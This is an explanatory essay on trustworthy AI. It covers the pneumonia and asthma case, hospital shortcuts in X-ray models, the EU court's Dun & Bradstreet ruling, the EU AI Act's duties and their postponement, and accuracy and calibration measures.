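The classic case is a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of a patient's features into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

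The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would send home patients with asthma, whose lower death rate depended on hospital care.

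Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients would show the same pattern and a model would score better by using it. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says such a model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

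The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew how to fix this, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but anyone could correct it by changing a single weight.

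Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a more flexible model that people could still read. The model draws a separate risk curve for each feature, adds ten terms for pairs of features, and sums the contributions. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It showed the asthma pattern again. It also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the 1990s. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk, Caruana says the old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too.

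Nobody looked inside that network, so we can only infer what it had learned. The evidence from chest X-rays is more direct. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A deep network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

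Much of the higher score came from telling the two hospitals apart. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861, because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data and NIH supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia. A second network, trained to name the hospital, correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of the image revealed the hospital without it.

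To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each group had a pneumonia rate of 5%, and the groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
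| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital an image came from predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to do on images from elsewhere. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the last column is imprecise, but the gap in performance between the training hospitals and Indiana was statistically significant for all four unbalanced groups.

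Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained networks on data with an even stronger shortcut, because all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network and found that it lost half its predictive performance on images from new hospitals. They used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output, to find suspicious regions, then edited the images to test whether those regions affected the prediction. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image about a millionfold.

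Newer models have the same weakness. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), Dawood, Branson and colleagues examined models that predict molecular features of a tumour from pictures of its tissue, as a cheap substitute for laboratory tests. Some appeared to detect mutations in the BRAF gene but, according to CLP Magazine, often relied on signs of microsatellite instability, another tumour feature that frequently accompanies the mutation. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested models within a single group of patients, such as those whose tumours all had the instability. Minhas, one of the researchers, concludes in a University of Warwick statement that doctors should not yet treat such tools as replacements for molecular tests.

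Training on more data has not removed the problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) covers large models pretrained on tissue images. All of them strongly represented which medical centre an image came from, and when they misclassified a cancer, the cause was often a resemblance to other images from the same centre. The second finding matters because a model may contain information that it doesn't use. In an experiment described in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), removing most of the hospital information from one such model reduced the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for identifying the disease only from 0.982 to 0.961. So Zech and colleagues' near-perfect hospital detector doesn't by itself show that the pneumonia network relied on the hospital. The experiment with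 the five groups is much better evidence of that.

These cases show that a high score on familiar data is a poor reason for trust, but not that people must understand a network's computations to find its errors. Zech and colleagues found the problem by testing at another hospital, Dawood and colleagues by testing within subgroups, and the pneumonia researchers by fitting a different model to the same data. Researchers can also look for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check whether features such as sharpness or contrast separate the positive from the negative images in a dataset. The networks detected both shortcuts in a popular COVID-19 collection and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

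Such tests work best when someone already suspects a particular shortcut. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that some shortcuts work at new hospitals, so a model can pass an external test while relying on one. Readable models can also leave patterns hidden or unexplained. The rule system of the 1990s revealed the asthma pattern but missed the one involving chest pain. The 2015 model shows a jump in risk at about age 86, and its developers can't say whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently or the jump is an accident of the fitting.

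### Decisions that people cannot contest

A person who thinks a decision is wrong needs to know what to argue against. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, gave this argument legal force in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. Yet the information she received indicated that her credit was very good.

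An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation. CK sued again. The next court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula and the value it gave her on each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer. The court then asked the EU court what the law required.

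This law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to personal data generally and is separate from the EU's AI Act. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect them. The EU court read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. It reasoned that the GDPR also lets people express their view of such a decision and contest it, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it.

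Giving the affected person the algorithm or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy the law, because neither is concise and intelligible enough for them. The complexity of a calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. A company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, and national law can't rule out access in advance.

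The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, in the small credit network from earlier, a higher income can lower the limit. An applicant would learn little from seeing the network's nine weights and biases, but if the lender told her that she would have received a higher limit with a lower income, she would have strong grounds to complain.

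The lender can discover this by running the network twice, without understanding it. So the argument from contestability may be weaker against black boxes than it first seems. CK's problem was secrecy, and the judgment doesn't depend on her score coming from a deep network. Still, with hundreds of inputs, the lender has to choose which changes to try, and the smallest change that would reverse a decision can be very hard to compute for a network. Knowing what would have changed the result also doesn't settle whether that factor should have counted. Some challenges don't require an account of the logic. A person whose file contains the wrong date of birth only needs to see the file, which the GDPR guarantees separately.

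### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose a hospital had used the pneumonia network, and a patient with asthma died at home because the network rated her risk as low. Her doctor followed the most accurate tool available. The developers never wrote a rule about asthma, and the hospital adopted a product that had passed its tests. We normally blame people for harm they could have foreseen and prevented, and all three can say they could not have foreseen this. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

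Opacity is more dangerous when the system has more autonomy. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine an opaque program that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard then checks the video and sees no weapon, the mistake does no harm. If the same program controls a weapon that attacks targets by itself, nobody may be able to stop it. Its users can't confine it to safe situations either, because they don't know which mistakes it tends to make. A human supervisor doesn't always help, since events may move too fast or the supervisor may defer to the machine.

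But ignorance of how a system works is a poor excuse for people who were aware of that ignorance. Wood and Rebera themselves note that using an unpredictable system may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability is dangerous. The hospital couldn't foresee the asthma error, but it could foresee errors of that kind, and it chose to go ahead. The law can also make a manufacturer compensate the victim of a defective product without proof that anyone was careless, though this doesn't settle who deserves blame.

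Wood and Rebera think that professionals with good character and well-trained judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they know at least a minimum about how the systems work. Their view depends heavily on that condition. Even a doctor with excellent judgement would have sent the patient home if she did not know that the network treated asthma as a good sign and had no other reason to doubt the score.

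### Weighing an output against other evidence

Doctors diagnose pneumonia from a patient's symptoms and history as well as the X-ray. Zech and colleagues' network was not given the symptoms or history. A doctor who combines its output with all this evidence needs to know whether the output adds anything to what she already knows.

Suppose a doctor starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a patient has pneumonia, or 20%. The patient is too ill to leave his bed, which doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. Then the network flags his X-ray. Flags are twice as common among patients with pneumonia as among others, so she doubles the odds again, to 1 to 1, or 50%. But if the network flagged the image only because it came from a portable scanner, which technicians bring to patients who can't get up, she has counted the same fact twice, and the right figure is still 33%.

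Tests at other hospitals may not reveal this, because portable scanners go to very ill patients almost everywhere. Zech and colleagues give a similar example of a network that learns to recognise a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. The network might score well at many hospitals but would only tell doctors what a colleague had already found, and could miss patients who don't have a tube yet. In the same way, a prediction about BRAF is of little use to a pathologist who already knows whether the tumour has microsatellite instability.

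One objection is that doctors often use evidence they can't explain. Many couldn't describe the chemistry behind a blood test, but they know roughly how often it is wrong and for whom. Jacovi and Miller describe a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question. If its users learn that it does much better for one group of people than for another, they can sensibly rely on it for the first group. The doctor with the flagged X-ray would benefit a lot from knowing how well the network does among patients with portable scans.

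However, dividing patients into narrower groups soon leaves too few in each to support such figures. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient allow 1,024 combinations. If the 14,199 people in the pneumonia data were spread evenly, each combination would have about 14 people, including one or two who died. For an unusual patient, a correct explanation of the particular output could help where the statistics can't. But an explanation may also just be reassuring. Jacovi and Miller cite a case in which a tool's interface could increase doctors' confidence without making them significantly more accurate.

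### Explaining one decision or knowing the whole model

Only the argument about contesting decisions always requires information about the individual case. A customer like CK gains nothing from learning that the scoring system is right 95% of the time, or that income is usually the most important factor.

Finding hidden errors, on the other hand, requires knowing how the model behaves overall. Sensible explanations for a hundred patients don't rule out a dangerous pattern that affects the next one. Petkovic (2022), in *It is not "accuracy vs. explainability"*, recommends that developers and outside auditors measure a model's accuracy and also check whether the features it depends on most make sense to experts in the field. Explanations of single outputs can help if somebody compares many of them, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they noticed how often their saliency maps highlighted the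 left-right markers.

Responsibility for a model's use requires different knowledge at different times. Before a hospital adopts a model, the people in charge need to know how it generally behaves, because that knowledge makes them answerable for the choice. If a patient dies, investigators will want to know why the model gave the output it did for that patient. A doctor weighing an output against other evidence can mostly manage with error rates for similar patients. She needs an explanation of the single output mainly when there are too few such patients to give a reliable error rate.

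The person who receives an explanation of a single output usually can't check it, which is a disadvantage compared with a test result. CK was told that her data had been weighted equally and that her credit was very good, but the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite.

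## What is the trustworthy AI agenda, and how does it divide its goals?

The trustworthy AI agenda is the effort to define the properties an AI system should have, measure them and, in some places, require them by law. Researchers and governments have drawn up lists of these properties because hidden errors, decisions that people can't contest and unclear responsibility are different problems, and no single technical fix would solve them all. The agenda took its name and much of its method from trustworthy computing, an older field that dealt with ordinary software.

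### From trustworthy computing to trustworthy AI

*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) traces the older field of trustworthy computing to *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report from the US National Academies. The US National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, started a programme called Trusted Computing in 2001, followed by Cyber Trust in 2004, Trustworthy Computing in 2007 and a fourth programme in 2011. Industry joined in January 2002, when Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing". The memo referred to a company white paper that named four pillars of trustworthiness: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. The first three are properties of a product, while business integrity is a property of the company that sells it. Later lists also mix properties of systems and organisations.

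According to Wing, by 2020 "trustworthy" had come to mean six properties of a computing system: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability (the system is up when someone needs it) and usability. For AI systems she adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability or explainability, and the ethical collection and use of data. She leaves the list open to properties not yet identified.

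These properties overlap, as she acknowledges. In one of her examples, an image classifier no longer recognises a stop sign because it has graffiti on it, which is a failure of robustness. If someone painted the graffiti to fool cars, it is also a failure of security, and if a car then drives into the junction, it is a failure of safety.

### Checking a model against its data

Wing wants to check at least some of these properties by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a property instead of testing it on one input after another. Computer scientists write the goal as

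$$M \models P$$

Here $M$ is the system, $P$ is the property, and the symbol between them means "satisfies". $M$ might be a program whose parts run at the same time and take turns using a file, and $P$ might be that the parts never all get stuck waiting for each other. A successful proof covers every possible run of the program. A failed attempt can turn up a counterexample, a run that violates $P$, which helps engineers fix the fault.

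For a model that learned from data, Wing adds the data, $D$, to the formula:

$$D, M \models P$$

$D$ includes both the data that developers already have and the unseen data that the model will meet in use. Whether a property holds can depend on which people $D$ covers. In the small credit network from earlier, let $P$ be the property that a higher income never lowers the limit. If $D$ covers every possible applicant, $P$ is false, and the applicant with savings of 2, whose limit fell when her income rose, is a counterexample. If $D$ covers only people whose income is at least as high as their savings, $P$ is true, because hidden unit B is zero for all of them, the limit is 2 × A, and A never falls as income rises. A lender could therefore have a valid proof for young employees while the model still lowers the limits of some pensioners with large savings when their income rises.

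The proof therefore depends on describing the unseen data correctly, and Wing asks how anyone could trust such a description. It may rest on the same assumptions developers made when they built the model. If they wrongly assumed that future patients would resemble past ones, a proof based on that assumption repeats the mistake. She suggests checking the description separately with statistical tools, or starting with one simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it whenever a check fails. Neither method guarantees that the description is right.

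It is also unclear how much $D$ should cover. A proof about ordinary software often holds for all inputs, but a face recognition model doesn't need to work on every conceivable collection of pictures. For robustness, one could require the output to stay the same under any sufficiently small change to the pixels. Wing finds it more interesting to cover changes that are meaningful for the task, such as rotating or darkening the image. The right choice depends on what the model is for. For example, a dent in a door should not change the output of a model that detects cars on the road, but it must change the output of one that inspects new cars in a factory.

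Wing's second reason why verification is harder for AI is that the models are "inherently probabilistic". This is only loosely true of deep networks. She describes the labels on a network's connections as probabilities, but they are weights, which can be negative or larger than 1, and most trained classifiers always give the same output for the same input. The uncertainty is mainly in the data. Her more general point still holds, because accuracy and most definitions of fairness concern rates over a population, and a proof about them has to deal with probabilities.

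Some items on Wing's list may never fit the formula. She notes that nobody has formalised transparency or ethics, and that doing so may be impossible. In the version published the following year, Wing (2021) adds that legal, policy and social rules could give such properties a context in which researchers could pose a question precise enough to check.

### Why four goals recur

Other lists include much the same goals. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. The US standards agency NIST named seven characteristics in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. *TrustLLM* (2024), a collection of tests for language models, starts from eight principles. The table groups their terms by subject.

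| Subject | Wing | EU expert group | NIST | *TrustLLM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy, reliability | Part of technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Truthfulness |
| Robustness | Robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Part of valid and reliable | Robustness |
| Interpretability | Interpretability or explainability, transparency | Transparency | Explainable and interpretable | Transparency (no tests) |
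| Fairness | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy |
| Safety and security | Safety, security, availability | Technical robustness and safety | Safe; secure and resilient | Safety |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability (no tests) |
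| Ethics, users and society | Ethical data and use, usability | Human agency and oversight; societal and environmental well-being | | Machine ethics |

Accuracy, robustness, interpretability and fairness appear in every column in some form, but so do privacy and accountability. How often a goal is listed therefore can't fully explain why machine-learning researchers concentrate on the first four.

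A better explanation is that these four can be studied as properties of a model. Suppose two hospitals use identical copies of a pneumonia network, but only one keeps records, names a doctor who answers for the network's use and investigates complaints. Given the same patients, the two copies make the same mistakes, react the same way to a blurred image and are equally hard to understand. Their error rates for men match, as do their error rates for women. The hospitals still differ in accountability, and no change in training could remove that difference. Whether the developers obtained the training images lawfully also depends on what people did. *TrustLLM* fits this explanation, because it lists accountability as a principle but doesn't test for it.

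The division isn't exact. Interpretability depends on who is trying to understand the model, and fairness depends on a choice among definitions that, as Wing points out, sometimes contradict one another. Researchers can work on both once someone has specified the reader or the definition, but neither can be determined from the model. Another reason the four goals are popular is that each can yield a score, which researchers can improve without leaving the lab or learning from hospital staff how a hospital works.

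Privacy, security and safety depend partly on the model and partly on the system around it. An attacker may be able to recover personal data from a model. One strict standard, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's record can change the probabilities of the outputs. But privacy also covers who may collect, store and see the data. In security, researchers usually treat inputs designed to fool a model as a robustness problem, while protecting the servers from intruders is ordinary computer security. Safety depends mostly on the larger system. A network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand may be safe enough in a car with radar and automatic brakes, but lethal in a car without them.

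### How the EU turns the goals into duties

One stated purpose of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, contains the two lists used to identify these systems. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services, including credit scoring. Annex I covers products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it at work. A software company that sells a credit-scoring network to a bank is the provider, and the bank is the deployer.

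The first requirements concern training and test data, which the European Commission's *Article 10* page says must currently be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the place and setting where the system will operate. A provider that trained a pneumonia network at two hospitals with very different disease rates, as Zech and colleagues did, would struggle to show this for a third hospital. The provider must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and act against them. Looking for bias may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. Only providers of high-risk systems used to have special permission to process such data for this purpose, but Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers and deployers of AI systems in general now have it,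 if the processing is strictly necessary.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it for as long as they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page contains no numbers. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, and providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The terminology can also cause confusion, because the article mentions inputs designed to make a model err under cybersecurity, whereas a machine-learning researcher would look for them under robustness.

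Article 13, the rule closest to interpretability, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state how accurate and robust the system is and which known circumstances could change that. They must also describe its performance for particular groups "when appropriate" and any technical means of explaining its outputs "where applicable". So the article doesn't appear to rule out a network whose outputs no expert can explain, as long as the deployer learns enough about the network's behaviour to use it properly.

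These three articles protect the applicant only indirectly, but Article 86 gives her the right to demand an explanation herself. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt.

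The data protection law behind CK's victory over Dun & Bradstreet applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 has no such condition, so it may help an applicant whose bank had an employee approve the score. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the older law may limit its practical effect. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The article requires them to be "clear and meaningful", which leaves open whether "income was the main factor" would be enough.

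### When the duties apply

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU had separated the regulation from a larger package of reforms to meet the August deadline. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, Articles 10, 13 and 15 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

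One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. Providers who follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without standards, they have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy means. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, which covers how AI providers manage quality, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

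The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again. But many existing systems will be exempt. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act will cover a high-risk system that was in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a credit-scoring network in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to meet Article 10. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

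Whether Article 86 applies yet is less clear. The postponement covers only the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in another part, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them haven't started to apply. The exemption for existing systems also seems to cover everything in use today. An applicant who relied on Article 86 now would probably face both objections.

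Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the reform from the opposite position to the consumer groups. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only provided more time.

### Can mathematics capture such a duty?

Engineers can't test whether a system is "sufficiently transparent", so Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024), in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, try to replace the phrase with something exact. They start from three duties. *Algorithmic transparency* means that the factors determining a result are visible to lawmakers, operators, users and the people affected. *Algorithmic accountability* determines who is responsible for harm. The *right to explanation* entitles an affected person to know all the relevant factors and how those factors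 applied to her. Boche and colleagues focus on transparency because they think the other two depend on it.

Their definition rests on the fact that a digital computer can't store most real numbers exactly. It works with approximations, and the same number has many. They describe a number $x$ by a sequence of fractions $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$ that closes in on it at a guaranteed speed:

$$|r_k - x| \le 2^{-k}$$

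The number 1, for example, could appear as 1, 1, 1, … or as 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. A program is transparent in their sense if its result depends only on the number and not on which sequence describes it. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone with a score of at least 1, and its program decides by checking whether the twentieth fraction is at least 1. The program approves an applicant whose score of 1 is written as the first sequence but rejects her if it is written as the second, so the decision depends on more than her score.

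Boche and colleagues prove that a problem has a transparent digital solution if and only if a computer can calculate the answer to any desired precision from such approximations. They apply this result to image reconstruction, as in MRI scanning, where a computer recovers a picture from fewer measurements than the picture has pixels. Many pictures fit the measurements, so one standard method, basis pursuit, picks the one with the smallest total brightness among those that fit within a set tolerance.

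An invented example shows what can go wrong when a scanner takes one measurement of a two-pixel image. The scanner records the first pixel plus $a$ times the second, where $a$ is a known property of the device, and the reading is 1 with a tolerance of 0.1. If $a$ is 0.999, the method makes the first pixel 0.9 and the second 0. If $a$ is 1.001, it makes the first 0 and the second about 0.899. The bright spot jumps from the first pixel to the second as $a$ passes 1, and a program with only an approximate value of $a$ can't always determine whether $a$ is above or below 1. The general theorem is that no digital algorithm can solve all such problems of a given size for tolerances below 1/4. This rules out transparent digital algorithms too, including any method of training a network to solve the problems.

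An idealised analog machine that handles real numbers exactly could solve the version without complex numbers, because it could compare $a$ with 1 directly. Boche and colleagues concede that physical noise may make such a machine impossible to build, and that its mathematical model can't compute square roots. Exactness also might not make the two-pixel scan more trustworthy. The measurement barely distinguishes the two pictures, so it would be more useful for a doctor to know that the bright spot could be in either place than to get one exact answer.

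The definition also differs greatly from what people usually mean by transparency. The lender's rule, "approve at 1 or above", is easy to understand, but it has no transparent digital implementation if scores can be any real number. (It does have one if all scores are whole numbers.) Boche and colleagues prove that a trained network made of standard parts is computable, so by their definition, running a network with billions of weights can be perfectly transparent even if no expert can explain a single output. They call their condition a minimum requirement and accept that a black box would need further analysis. Checking the condition can show that a computer doesn't distort the problem it is supposed to solve, but a bank would still have to work out how to satisfy Article 13, and an applicant what to put in her complaint.

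### Is "trustworthy" the right word?

Some critics object to the label itself. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had sat on the EU expert group, wrote in 2019 that trustworthy AI was a marketing story invented by industry, and that only people can be trustworthy. He is right about machines if trust is defined strictly, so that only something capable of betrayal, such as a friend but not an alarm clock, can be trusted. Supporters can reply that the word is shorthand for a list of properties that a system either has or lacks. A customer can't easily refute an advertisement that calls a model trustworthy, but if the instructions claim 95% accuracy, the customer can test the model and complain. However, this reply depends on a duty to publish such figures. In the EU that duty won't bind providers of high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, and the NIST framework is voluntary.

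The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have a different complaint, that the AI Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and regulates systems by how much risk they pose. Suppose a regulator allows a credit model to wrongly reject 2% of good applicants. That limit may be sensible for the whole population, but an applicant from a group with a 20% rate of wrongful rejection has little reason to trust the model. Calling it trustworthy could persuade her to rely on it more than she should.

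In the Act's defence, regulators can set and enforce limits on risk, but they can't legislate for what each person has reason to trust. The Act also goes beyond overall risk, since Article 10 requires checks for bias and Article 86 gives individuals a claim to an explanation. The criticism still applies to the label, because a system can be trustworthy for one purpose or person and not for another. For instance, the pneumonia models of the 1990s might have suited an insurer but not a doctor.

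## What does accuracy require beyond a high test score?

The accuracy figure that the AI Act will require in a high-risk system's instructions is an estimate. Users want to know how often the model will be wrong on cases it has yet to meet. Statisticians call this the expected error, or risk, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write it as

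$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X$ an input, $Y$ the right answer, $\ell$ the loss, and $P$ the source of the cases. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases from that source. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected error is the error rate.

Developers estimate how often a model will be wrong on future cases by setting some data aside before training and counting the errors on it. A model that gets 50 of 1,000 held-out cases wrong has an estimated error rate of 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The data must be new to the model because a large network can memorise its training examples. Developers also make the estimate unreliable if they try many versions on the same test set and keep the best one, since its score is probably partly due to luck.

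A held-out test score is a valid estimate of a model's future accuracy only if the test cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same source. Under that assumption, the test gives a guarantee about average performance, even if nobody understands the model. The assumption failed for Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network on X-rays from Indiana. This is an example of distribution shift, which is a robustness problem.

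### What kind of errors?

Even a valid figure can mislead. Suppose a network screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have, with these results:

| | Has the disease | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

The network classifies 9,495 people correctly, so its accuracy is about 95%. A program that labeled everyone healthy would be 99% accurate, even though it would miss every patient.

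Sensitivity is the share of sick people that the network flags, here 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people that it clears, here 95%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are sick, which is what a person who has just been flagged wants to know. Here it is only 90 out of 585, or 15%. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who are healthy, is 99.9%.

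Predictive value depends on how common the disease is. In a specialist clinic where 3,000 out of 10,000 patients have it, a network with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 2,700 sick people and 350 healthy ones. A flag would then be right 89% of the time, although overall accuracy would fall slightly, to 93.5%. Pneumonia was far more common among Mount Sinai's X-rays than among the NIH's, so a flag from the same network could be right much more often at Mount Sinai.

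### Calibration

A probability would be more useful to a doctor than a yes-or-no flag, provided she can trust the number. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. AUC can't test calibration because it depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*:

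$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, each bin holds half the answers, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

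The ECE can depend on the choice of bins. If 70 of the answers given at 60% confidence had been right, the ECE would be 0.10 with two bins but 0 with one, because the overconfident and underconfident answers would cancel out. A model can also have a perfect ECE without its confidence scores being informative. In the original example, 140 of the 200 answers are right, so a model that gave every answer 70% confidence would have an ECE of 0, but nobody could use its scores to tell which answers were more likely to be right.

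The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in its answer and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model with two confidence levels scores 0.205 and the one that always gives 70% scores 0.21, so the more informative model does slightly better despite its worse calibration.

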